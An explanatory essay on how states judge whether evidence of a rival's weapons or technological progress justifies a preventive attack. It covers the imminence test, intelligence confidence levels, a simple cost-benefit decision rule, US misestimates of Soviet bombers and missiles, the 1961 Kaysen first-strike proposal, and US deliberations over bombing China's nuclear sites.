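# How states judge whether evidence of a rival's technological breakthrough justifies an attack

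## What is a preventive attack, and what must a state know before launching one?

A preventive attack uses force to stop a rival from gaining a capability that might threaten the attacker later. A preemptive attack uses force against a rival that the attacker believes is about to strike. Politicians tend to call both preemptive because the word carries less blame, but most well-known cases are preventive. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, the United States led an invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the United States and Israel bombed Iran in 2025 and 2026. Each time, the attacker had to judge from partial intelligence how far a weapons program had advanced. Strategists now ask how a government would make the same judgment about a rival's progress in artificial intelligence (AI).

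The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up the preventive motive as "better now than later". A government expects a rival to gain on it, fears that it will then have to make concessions or fight on worse terms, and prefers to use force while it still has the advantage. A preemptor, by contrast, does not want a war but thinks one is coming and hopes to strike first. Even if the rival is not on course to overtake the attacker, a limited gain can be enough to motivate a preventive attack if it carries the rival across an important military threshold, most clearly the nuclear one. Even so, most such gains pass without an attack. Britain did not fight to stop the rise of the United States at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union or China from getting the bomb.

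Preventive and preemptive attacks require different knowledge. A state considering a preemptive attack needs to know that its rival will attack and roughly when, and it can look for massing troops or missiles on the launch pad. A state considering a preventive attack has to forecast what its rival will be able to do, and will want to do, some years from now. Real cases do blur, and some analysts doubt that anyone can separate the two cleanly. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, attributed much of the distinction to moral preference rather than analysis.

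### The test of imminence

The legal difference between a pre-emptive and a preventive attack is whether the rival's own attack is imminent. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another, and Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments hold that this right also applies when an attack is about to begin.

That view goes back to the destruction of the *Caroline*, a steamboat that American sympathisers were using in December 1837 to supply rebels against British rule in Canada. A British-led party crossed the border at night, seized the boat, set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. In the diplomatic correspondence that followed, the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, set out the test that lawyers still start from: Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming,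 leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

Governments have loosened the conditions for striking first in self-defence, though. In January 2017, Jeremy Wright set out the British government's reading in *Attorney General's speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies*. He adopted a list of factors by Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the Foreign Office. It covers how immediate the threat is, how probable an attack is, whether the attack would be part of a continuing pattern, how much damage it would do, and whether it might be stopped later with less loss of life. Wright had terrorist groups in mind rather than states with weapons programs, and he rejected using force to prevent a threat from materialising. On the British reading, a preventive attack is therefore unlawful.

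A commentary published within days, Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"*, pointed out that Wright had conflated two tests, one based on when the enemy's attack will come and the other on when the last good chance to stop it will pass. These times usually coincide, but they can differ, as when a state is about to send an armed group across a border, where it will scatter and strike weeks later. The attack is not close, but the chance to stop it is about to pass. Webster's phrase, which Wright had misquoted, describes the necessity of acting rather than the nearness of the attack, so it gives some support to the second test.

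This matters because a nuclear program can meet the second test years before anyone has a bomb to use. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania published that argument for Israel's June 2025 strikes on Iran: defence against an Iranian nuclear weapon would be nearly impossible once Iran had fielded one, so Israel could reasonably treat the moment as its last feasible opportunity. Terry Gill, a professor of military law, answered in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that a test without any time limit makes self-defence almost the same as preventive war. He would require persuasive evidence that the rival can mount a serious attack in the foreseeable future, that it has taken concrete steps towards one, and that only force would stop it. He found no open sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack, and negotiations were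 still going on when Israel struck. Other scholars split along similar lines, but *Operation Rising Lion and the Self-Defense Condition of Immediacy*, also from the Lieber Institute, found that they at least agreed that the strikes presumptively broke Article 2(4) and that only self-defence could excuse them.

The American case for attacking Iran again in February 2026 shows how hard the imminence test is to meet. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the threat was imminent because Israel was about to attack Iran, and Iran would then hit American forces. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) objected that this doubles the uncertainty, since the attacker must correctly predict what two governments will do. If each prediction has an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that both are right is only 64 percent. The larger objection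 was that the United States had planned the Israeli attack jointly with Israel and could have stopped it. Seven weeks later, in a memorandum reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the State Department's legal adviser argued instead that the strikes were part of an armed conflict already under way and that the United States was defending Israel as well as itself. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026) noted that the memorandum did not claim an Iranian attack was imminent.

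### Capability and intent

Whatever the law requires, judging whether a rival is a threat means assessing both its capability (what it can do, or soon will be able to do) and its intent (what it means to do with that capability). A rival poses little danger if it has a bomb but no wish to use it or threaten others with it, or if it is hostile but has no means of doing harm.

A rival's capability leaves physical traces and changes slowly, because a factory takes years to build. Intent is harder to judge because it exists in the minds of a few leaders, who can change their minds quickly. Outsiders must infer it from speeches, intercepted conversations, defectors and past conduct, any of which may mislead. A state considering a preventive attack must also predict the rival's future intent, which the rival may not have formed yet. Levy finds that governments are more willing to attack when they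 expect the rival to exploit its new strength. Israeli leaders became more willing to attack when Egypt bought arms from Czechoslovakia in 1955, because they already believed that a second war was inevitable.

A rival's nuclear capability is hard to judge separately from its intent because nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning the same equipment serves civilian and military purposes. Patrick Sullivan, the director of the Modern War Institute at West Point, observed before the June 2025 strikes that every successful weapons program has drawn on peaceful nuclear research. A photograph of a reactor is therefore weak evidence of a weapons program without a judgment about what the state intends. Capability alone also fails as a legal justification for an attack. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq, the United States told the Security Council that the capacity to destroy another state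 does not by itself justify force against the state that has it.

### What intelligence can supply

Analysts start from observables, the signs of a program that outsiders can detect, such as a new cooling tower in a satellite photograph. Producing nuclear material creates many observables because it takes large plants and a lot of equipment. Weaponization, the work of turning that material into a usable bomb, creates few because it can be done in ordinary laboratories.

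US intelligence agencies form judgments from such fragments and attach a confidence level to each: high, moderate or low. The level describes how well the sources support the judgment, though people often mistake it for a probability. High confidence generally means good information from several independent sources, moderate confidence means credible information with little corroboration, and low confidence means fragmentary information or doubtful sources. An agency that relies on one untested informant might judge that a rival "probably" has a secret plant, and hold that view with low confidence. A leader needs to know both the probability and the confidence level, because an estimate of 70 percent that rests on one informant could drop to 20 percent when another informant talks. That possibility is a reason to look for another informant.

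A state assessing a rival can make two kinds of error. A false positive is wrongly concluding that the rival has or is building a capability. In 2002, American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but searchers found no stockpiles after the invasion. A false negative is failing to detect a capability that is real. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western agencies missed most of Iraq's effort to enrich uranium. With the same evidence, a government can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If it acts on weak evidence, it will stop more real programs but also bomb more sites where no program exists.

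### A simple decision rule

How much evidence is enough? A little arithmetic helps. Let *p* be the probability that the program is real and dangerous, *h* the harm if it succeeds, *s* the chance that a strike stops it, and *c* the cost of striking, in the same units as *h*. A state that does nothing expects to lose *p* × *h*. A state that strikes pays *c* for certain and still suffers the harm if the program was real and the strike failed, so it expects to lose *c* + *p* × (1 − *s*) × *h*. Striking is the smaller loss only if

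*p* > *c* / (*s* × *h*)

If the harm is 100 and the chance of success is 0.5, the denominator is 50. If the strike's downsides total 10, any probability above 0.2 justifies the attack. If they total 60, the threshold is 1.2, so even certainty does not justify the attack, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

So there is no fixed standard of proof. When a government would lose little by attacking, it may reasonably do so on evidence that is more likely wrong than right. At a probability of 0.25, it would hit a harmless target three times in four, and attacking would still be the better choice. When a government would lose a great deal by attacking, better intelligence about the program cannot justify a strike. The quality of the evidence affects the decision only between these extremes.

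The rule is also very sensitive to *h*. A leader who regards a rival's bomb as a threat to national survival might raise the harm from 100 to 10,000, and a strike that costs 60 would then be justified at a probability of just over 1 percent. Much of the argument over preventive attack is about whether leaders estimate that harm honestly. A rival can acquire a bomb and never use it, so *p* has to cover intent as well as capability. If a program is 90 percent likely to be real, but its owner is only 30 percent likely to do serious harm with it, *p* is 0.27, and even proof that the program exists would raise it only to 0.3.

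The drawbacks of attacking are no easier to estimate. They include retaliation and may include damage to the attacker's standing. Levy cites Scott Silverstone's argument that Britain and France held back when Germany remilitarised the Rhineland in 1936 partly because they feared that even a successful war would leave an unstable and illegitimate order.

The rule compares a strike only with doing nothing, but a threatened state can usually also negotiate, find allies, arm itself or resort to sabotage. Suppose *p* is 0.5, and inspections that cost 2 would have a 0.4 chance of stopping the program. The strike that costs 10 yields a net gain of 15, so it passes the test, but inspections are the better choice because they yield 18.

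The formula also leaves out the rival's reaction. It assumes that a failed strike changes nothing and that a strike on a harmless program wastes only the resources used. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (Belfer Center, 2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that an attack can make things worse. A state with only a few research facilities may decide that rebuilding is not worth it, but one that can already make its own nuclear material may hide its plants underground and rush towards a bomb it had not yet decided to build. She and Sullivan both hold that the Osirak raid had this kind of effect on Iraq. An attack based on a false positive can therefore lead a rival to start the weapons program the attacker feared.

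### The price of waiting

The last omission is the option to wait and learn more. Evidence generally improves as a program nears success, because its facilities grow, more people know about them, and eventually there is something to test. But the chance of stopping the program safely falls over the same period, because its owner can disperse and bury equipment, and engineers who have mastered a process can rebuild it. Braut-Hegghammer expects a strike to delay an advanced program less than it would delay one still in early research. There can also be a physical deadline. Israel said it had to bomb Osirak before the reactor started up, since bombing it afterwards could have caused a meltdown.

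If the harm is still 100, the cost is still 10, and *p* is 0.4, an immediate strike with a 0.5 chance of success has an expected net gain of 10. Suppose instead that the state could wait a year without the danger arriving and learn for certain whether the program is real. It would then strike only if the program were real. If its chance of success had fallen to 0.4 by then, waiting would have an expected net gain of 12 and would be the better choice. If it had fallen to 0.3, the gain from waiting would be only 8, and an immediate strike would be better. The two options are equal at 0.35. In practice, a year of spying seldom ends in certainty. A government in this position also needs to know how fast its chance of success is falling, which may be harder to estimate than whether the program exists.

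Waiting for a successful test is the riskiest course, because by then a botched attack could bring nuclear retaliation. One alternative is to attack when the rival's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, shrinks to a few weeks or months. But Sullivan points out that this requires intelligence with no uncertainty, which governments almost never have, so they are tempted to act earlier to be safe. If they act early enough, a peaceful energy program becomes a target. He concludes that a nuclear program probably has no natural tipping point at which an attack becomes a last resort, and that a government has to choose one.

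## How did the United States misjudge Soviet bombers and missiles, and why did it not attack?

The United States was the first country to face the choice of whether to attack a nuclear rival in peacetime because of its technological advances. Between 1945 and 1961 it had to estimate how close the Soviet Union was to an atomic bomb, then how many long-range bombers it would build, and finally how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach American cities in about half an hour. American agencies expected the bomb later than it came and greatly overestimated the number of bombers and missiles. Some officers and officials argued for attacking first, but no president did. The most detailed proposal for a limited first strike came in 1961, when the intelligence was at its best.

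### The Soviet bomb of 1949

In October 1946, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates made its first forecast of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, putting it between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 its analysts had moved towards the later date, giving mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

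Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, shows that much of the forecast depended on estimates of Soviet uranium, because analysts could see almost nothing of the Soviet program. The United States and Britain had taken control of the rich deposits elsewhere, and prewar geological surveys showed little good ore in the Soviet Union. The analysts concluded that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, and they based the rest of the timetable on the American wartime bomb project. But the Soviets had German specialists and spies inside the American project, and they knew that a bomb could work.

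Better evidence had already reached Washington. In December 1946, a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Shipping papers later showed the calcium going to a uranium plant near Moscow. It was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. CIA analysts saw that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they dismissed the idea because they estimated that the Soviets had too little ore for a project of that size.

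On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles from the Soviet test on its filters. This was the 112th alert from a new detection system, according to Burr (2009), and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. Laboratories confirmed that a plutonium bomb had exploded in late August, and President Harry Truman announced it on 23 September. The CIA's estimators had so little contact with the scientists that on 20 September they issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

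### The argument for preventive war, 1945–1954

Anyone in Washington who wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb would have thought they had years left. Soon after the Second World War, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, argued that the United States should destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The military historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread and influenced postwar planning, though leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the idea of striking first.

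The Soviet test made the argument more urgent. Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the case that American superiority in atomic weapons would never be greater, and that a larger stockpile would count for little once the Soviets had a couple of hundred bombs, enough to destroy the centres of American industry, which might be soon. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace. The administration disowned the speech. Days later the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week if ordered to.

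The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret policy review of April 1950, had already considered war as one of four possible courses, alongside continuing existing policies, isolation and a rapid military build-up. It recommended the build-up. It argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. It also doubted that an attack would work, because atomic bombing alone would probably not force the Soviet government to surrender, and the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. Under the decision rule, an attack had a low chance of success and would have brought very heavy losses. Truman told the country in September 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

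Not attacking also had a drawback. Burr notes that the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's plan to invade the South. But the advocates of war overestimated how fast the American advantage was disappearing. Air Force intelligence estimated in October 1949 that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. Burr points out that the Soviets could have delivered only a few bombs even at the end of 1951, and that they began making them in large numbers only in 1953.

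President Dwight Eisenhower considered preventive war more seriously than his public statements suggested. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device, he wrote to his secretary of state that an endless arms race might force the country to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the best moment. The next year a study group for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, suggested that the government consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace. Eisenhower decided against it. He told senior officers that victory would leave a starving wasteland from the Elbe to Vladivostok, and asked what the civilised world would do about it. By the start of 1955 official policy expressly ruled out preventive war.

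### The bomber gap

By 1955, concern had shifted from Soviet bombs to the aircraft that could carry them. At rehearsals and displays near Moscow that year, Western attachés saw formations of a new long-range jet bomber, the Bison, and counted 28 at one display. The Soviets had almost certainly flown the same aircraft past more than once. American analysts combined such sightings with estimates of Soviet factory capacity and projected that the Soviets would have several hundred heavy bombers by the end of the decade. The highest forecasts were about 800.

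In July 1956 the CIA began to check the bomber estimates with the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. That month's photographs covered nine long-range bomber bases and showed no Bisons. By February 1960 the intelligence agencies had lowered their joint estimate for the middle of that year to 135 heavy bombers. Congress had meanwhile voted extra money for the American equivalent, the B-52, and by 1961 the American war plan included 447 of them.

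Eisenhower could not publish the photographs without admitting that he was sending spy planes over Soviet territory, so the public alarm outlasted the evidence for it. Correcting the bomber estimate also contributed to the overestimate of Soviet missiles. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review, the Soviet cutback in bombers partly influenced the estimators, who presumed it was in favour of missiles.

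### The missile gap

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies followed the missile tests using radar in Turkey, intercepted radio signals from missiles in flight, and U-2 photographs of the launch site at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. They detected almost every successful launch and worked out the missile's range and likely warhead.

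The intelligence agencies knew much less about how many missiles the Soviets were building and where they were deploying them. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the joint estimates, admitted in a briefing note of February 1961 that evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but the agencies produced them because military planners needed figures and the ICBM was the one threat the United States could not counter.

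These figures came from National Intelligence Estimates, which the intelligence agencies wrote jointly and in which any agency could record a dissent. In December 1957 the agencies thought the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs by mid-1960 to mid-1961. By February 1960 they had lowered their forecast to 140 to 200 missiles on launchers for mid-1961, according to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. In August 1960 they could no longer agree on one forecast. Their estimate, published in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, set out three possible Soviet programs. The CIA's director backed one, the Air Force a larger one, and the Army and Navy a much smaller one.

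In September 1961, the estimate of Soviet launchers fell sharply to between 10 and 25, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. Even that was too high. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the episode, reproduces a later count of four.

| Date of estimate | Agency | Launchers, mid-1961 | Launchers, mid-1963 |
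|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Joint estimate | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| Later count | CIA | 4 | 91 |

In August 1960, the lowest American forecast of how many intercontinental missiles the Soviets would have the following summer was about twelve times too high, and the CIA's was nearly forty times too high. A year later, with good photographs, the agencies forecast a range for 1963 that proved correct.

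### Why the forecasts were so high

The analysts based their estimates on what Soviet industry could produce. The low end of their February 1960 estimate was based on the output of one missile factory, and the high end on the output of two. They also tried to work out how many missiles a Soviet planner would want. By August 1960 they had calculated how many it would take to destroy American bomber bases, but the answer depended too much on their assumptions to be useful. They still expected a large force, because the Soviets had the means to build one and strong reasons to want it.

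American analysts missed a decision Soviet leaders made in about 1958 to deploy very few of their first ICBMs, which were huge and needed elaborate launch sites, and to wait for a smaller model. Because the Soviets kept testing the first missile, the analysts expected them to deploy it widely. Early preparations for the newer missiles added to the confusion.

Most U.S. intelligence agencies gave too little weight to their failure to find launch sites. In early 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected locations and confirmed just one, the test range at Tyuratam. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA branch that studied missiles, calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles could require as many as 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Nobody could find signs of an effort on that scale. But most of the agencies reasoned that the lack of evidence did not prove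 there were no missiles, since the U-2 had photographed only part of the country. Army intelligence objected in the August estimate that these negative findings were themselves evidence, and that ignoring them led to unrealistically high estimates.

Who was right depended on how much of the country the cameras had covered. Suppose a rival has ten launch complexes scattered at random, and a photograph of one always reveals it. A search of a tenth of the territory would miss all ten about 35 percent of the time, so finding nothing would prove little, whereas a search of half the territory would miss all ten only about 0.1 percent of the time.

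Institutional interests pushed the services' estimates apart. A large Soviet missile force would justify more American bombers and missiles, most of which belonged to the Air Force. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for the same budget, and each service's estimate suited its own case for money. The Air Force kept its list of suspected launch sites from the other agencies until the interagency committee formally demanded it. Yet interest cannot explain the whole error, because the Army and Navy had no reason to exaggerate and their estimate of 50 was still too high.

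Senators Lyndon Johnson, Stuart Symington and John F. Kennedy used the higher figures to attack Eisenhower over the gap, and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. When the administration said it now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build, Johnson held hearings on why the "yardstick" had changed. The new method was an improvement, but many senators thought it looked like a trick to make the threat seem smaller.

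The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error. He announced in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. Khrushchev was advertising missiles he did not have, hoping to gain the political benefits of strength without paying for it. Ten years earlier, Stalin had done the opposite, hiding a real bomb so that the Americans would not speed up their own program. A government judging a rival's statements therefore cannot assume that the rival will always understate, or always overstate, what it has.

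Satellite photographs settled the question. Eisenhower had approved Corona, the first American photographic satellite program, in February 1958. It succeeded on its fourteenth attempt, in August 1960, and that satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. The photographs showed that many suspected missile sites were something else. Analysts could recognise the real sites because they resembled the launch pads at the test range. By September 1961, analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to contain missile sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had reported in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing.

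Between 1957 and 1961, many American leaders believed that the Soviet Union was about to overtake them in the most important weapon of the time. That belief is the classic motive for preventive war, yet the United States responded by building its own missiles and looking harder for Soviet ones. One reason was that the intelligence agencies did not expect a Soviet lead to be decisive. In February 1960 they judged that even 400 to 500 Soviet missiles would not save the Soviet Union from retaliation by airborne bombers, submarines, aircraft carriers and protected missile sites. The other reason was that, apart from the test range, no one knew where the missiles were, so even a general who believed there were 200 launchers could not have told his bombers where to find them.

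### Berlin, 1961: when better intelligence made an attack thinkable

The United States learned the true state of Soviet forces during a crisis over Berlin. In June 1961 Khrushchev demanded a German peace treaty by December that would end the Western position in West Berlin, and in August East Germany began to wall off the city. American and allied troops could not hold it against the Soviet army. If the fighting went badly and the United States turned to nuclear weapons, its only plan was SIOP-62, which called for launching up to 3,423 weapons at the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Planners expected the full attack to kill 54 percent of the Soviet population. It would have struck China even if China had stayed out of the war.

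Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, questioned whether a large nuclear attack would be the right next step if the Soviets beat back three divisions on the East German border. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), he sketched a much smaller first strike, aimed only at the forces that could reach the United States. He counted 88 targets: 46 bomber bases, 26 northern airfields where the bombers would stop on the way, and 2 aiming points at each of at most 8 missile sites.

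The first wave would attack 62 bomber bases and missile sites. Kaysen assumed that 21 of them lay close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both, which reduced the number of aircraft needed from 62 to 41. He raised this to 55 to allow for losing a quarter of them on the way. They would fly in low, under Soviet radar, and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes. Attacks on the stopover airfields would follow an hour later. He expected the first raid to kill between 500,000 and 1 million Soviet people. The rest of the American force would stay in reserve, threatening Soviet cities to persuade Khrushchev not to retaliate.

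Nobody could have drawn up this plan a year earlier, when the CIA was forecasting 150 launchers and could not locate any outside the test range. The new intelligence made the Soviet force look both smaller and possible to destroy. By the definitions used here, Kaysen's strike was not a preventive attack, because he meant it for use if a war over Berlin was already going badly. But like the preventive wars that some had advocated since 1945, it depended on exploiting a temporary Soviet weakness.

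Even good intelligence about Soviet missiles left large gaps, because bombers carried more than three-quarters of the explosive power that Kaysen attributed to the Soviet long-range force. A raid could miss bombers that were in the air or at other airfields, and missile submarines that were at sea. According to the September estimate, the Soviet Union also had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. Kaysen calculated that even a few megatons reaching American cities would kill between 5 and 13 million people. He thought the raid had "a fair probability" of substantial success, but said that its assumptions needed careful study and exercises.

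On 19 September Kennedy's military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, sent the Joint Chiefs a list of the president's questions, including whether a limited first strike was feasible. The next day Kennedy met General Thomas Power, who commanded the strategic bombers. According to Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, Power doubted the new low figures for Soviet missiles and wanted to resume U-2 flights. He also advised that if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the key Soviet weapons. Kennedy made no recorded reply, but he asked how quickly the Soviets could launch. The answer, a week later, was 5 to 10 minutes if the missiles were fuelled and the crews on alert, and up to three hours if they were on routine standby. A raid that needed 15 minutes over its targets could therefore catch all of the missiles or very few,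 depending on how ready they were.

The plan went no further. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended SIOP-62 in October and in effect turned down Kaysen's alternative. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, also opposed limited nuclear options for Berlin, according to *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*. Kennedy had reason to be wary of a bold plan. The American Prospect (1994) recounts that he lost confidence in the CIA and the Joint Chiefs after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba that April. Burr concludes that Kennedy was more interested in finding ways to avoid using nuclear weapons at all. By then, Kennedy was exchanging private letters with Khrushchev in search of a settlement.

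Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October. Four days later Kennedy had Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, tell business leaders that the United States did not have to believe Soviet boasts about missiles, and that its forces could destroy any attacker even after being struck first. The administration used what it knew to deter the Soviet Union instead of attacking it, though Gilpatric did not disclose how few missiles the Americans had found. This was risky, because Khrushchev now knew that his bluff had failed, and while his missiles could still reach Europe, few could reach the United States. In 1962 he shipped medium-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to repair that weakness.

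## Why did Washington consider attacking Chinese and North Korean nuclear sites and hold back?

While the United States was learning how few missiles the Soviet Union had, it was watching China try to build an atomic bomb. In 1963 and 1964 the Kennedy and Johnson administrations studied ways to bomb or sabotage the Chinese program. Thirty years later, the Clinton administration prepared a plan to bomb North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon. Both attacks would have been preventive. American officials knew where at least some of the targets were, and neither country could hit American cities in return, yet no president ordered an attack.

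### What the photographs showed

Mao Zedong authorised a nuclear weapons program in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. He told party leaders the following year that China needed the bomb if it did not want to be bullied (Burr, 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960–1964 Part II*). The Soviet Union helped at first, but the two governments fell out, and China had to continue alone from 1959.

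A country can make the core of a nuclear bomb from plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a chemical plant then separates it from the fuel. Highly enriched uranium comes from a plant that raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 1 percent to about 90 percent. Every nuclear power before China had started with plutonium, partly because a first bomb needs much less of it. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, show that American analysts assumed from the start that China would do the same.

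That assumption shaped how analysts read their photographs. In March 1963, a U-2 flown from Taiwan photographed a heavily guarded complex at Baotou. It looked like a French plutonium plant, so they concluded that it contained a small plutonium reactor. In fact, the Chinese had built it to make a uranium compound used in enrichment.

American photographs had shown the enrichment plant at Lanzhou since 1959. Officials at the US arms control agency calculated that the building could hold about 1,800 of the compressor stages that push uranium gas through filters. They thought weapons-grade uranium required 4,000, so they treated the plant as unfinished. But it produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January 1964. The Nationalists' intelligence service had reported activity there in 1963, but nobody in Washington appears to have believed the report.

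In early August 1964, satellite photographs of Lop Nur, in the deserts of western China, showed a 325-foot tower, bunkers and part of a circle nearly four miles across marked on the ground. A satellite had photographed the area in December 1961, but no one had recognised it as a test site. The joint estimate of 26 August, CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), said the site could be ready in about two months but concluded that China would probably not test a bomb until after the end of the year.

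The analysts thought the reactor at Baotou had started no earlier than late 1963 and that China would need at least 18 months from then to make a bomb, which ruled out a test before mid-1965. They admitted that it was odd to prepare the Lop Nur test site with nothing to test, but China had timed the parts of other projects poorly, and the site was so remote that work might have started early. A second, hidden reactor would also have explained the test tower there. The analysts thought this unlikely, although they had photographed only about half of the areas with suitable terrain.

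The analysts had to weigh a direct sighting of the tower against a chain of inference, and the result depended on how sure they were of the inference. Suppose they had first given a 10 percent chance that China had another source of bomb material. If the chance of China building the tower by August was 90 percent with that material and 20 percent without it, seeing the tower should have raised the chance of another source to 33 percent. "Probably not this year" would still have been a fair conclusion. Had they started at 40 percent, the tower would have raised it to 75 percent. Their mistake lay more in having so little doubt about plutonium beforehand than in how they read the new photographs.

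Two nuclear advisers, Albert and Richard Latter, told a senior CIA official that the agency was wrong to assume a plutonium bomb. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, did not know about the uranium either, but he was certain the Chinese would not have put up a tower unless a test was close. Whiting had also seen a report that Premier Zhou Enlai had told the president of Mali to expect a test in October, according to Burr's *The United States, China, and the Bomb*.

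On 15 October CIA scientists reversed the August judgment and said a test could come at any time, probably within six to eight months. China exploded its bomb the next day. American laboratories analysed the radioactive debris and found uranium-235 instead of plutonium. Weeks later, State Department analysts still could not explain where China had got enough of it.

### Looking for a way to stop China

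Kennedy had been thinking about using force since early 1963. In January, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act. William Foster, the head of the arms control agency, later recalled Kennedy saying that an "anonymous airplane" might take out the Chinese plants, since there were only a couple. At a White House meeting that June, Foster suggested that Washington and Moscow together could deal with China, even if it took an "accidental drop" on its facilities. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) showed that government editors had cut that phrase from the published record.

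The Joint Chiefs of Staff were more cautious. In April 1963 they sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to coerce China into signing a nuclear test ban, ranging from propaganda and blockade to conventional bombing and a single tactical nuclear weapon. In a covering note, General Curtis LeMay called overt force unrealistic because China might retaliate and, even if it signed under pressure, might not keep its word. Soviet cooperation, though, could make the difference between a wider war and quick Chinese submission.

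In July 1963 Kennedy therefore told Averell Harriman, his envoy at the test ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action against it. Historians disagree about what "action" meant. Burr and Richelson think it could have included a military strike, while Lawrence Freedman argues that Kennedy had nothing specific in mind.

Khrushchev would not discuss action against China's nuclear sites. He told Harriman that countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest and that China would become more restrained once it had them. Hughes (1963), in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition of a Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, told the secretary of state that September that the Soviet leadership clearly opposed a Chinese bomb. But helping the United States attack another communist country would have ruined Khrushchev's standing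 in the communist world.

In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, son of the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek, proposed that commandos from Taiwan raid China's nuclear plants if the Americans supplied transport and technical help. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach Baotou without being shot down. He said that after the Bay of Pigs he wanted plans based on realistic appraisals rather than hope. The two governments agreed to study the idea. That autumn a Nationalist pilot tried and failed to fly a U-2 with an infrared camera over Baotou to learn whether the supposed reactor was running, which would have put it off limits to attack.

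In December, the Joint Chiefs also finished a plan for conventional bombing. It needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites, but nothing seems to have come of that suggestion.

### The case for leaving China alone

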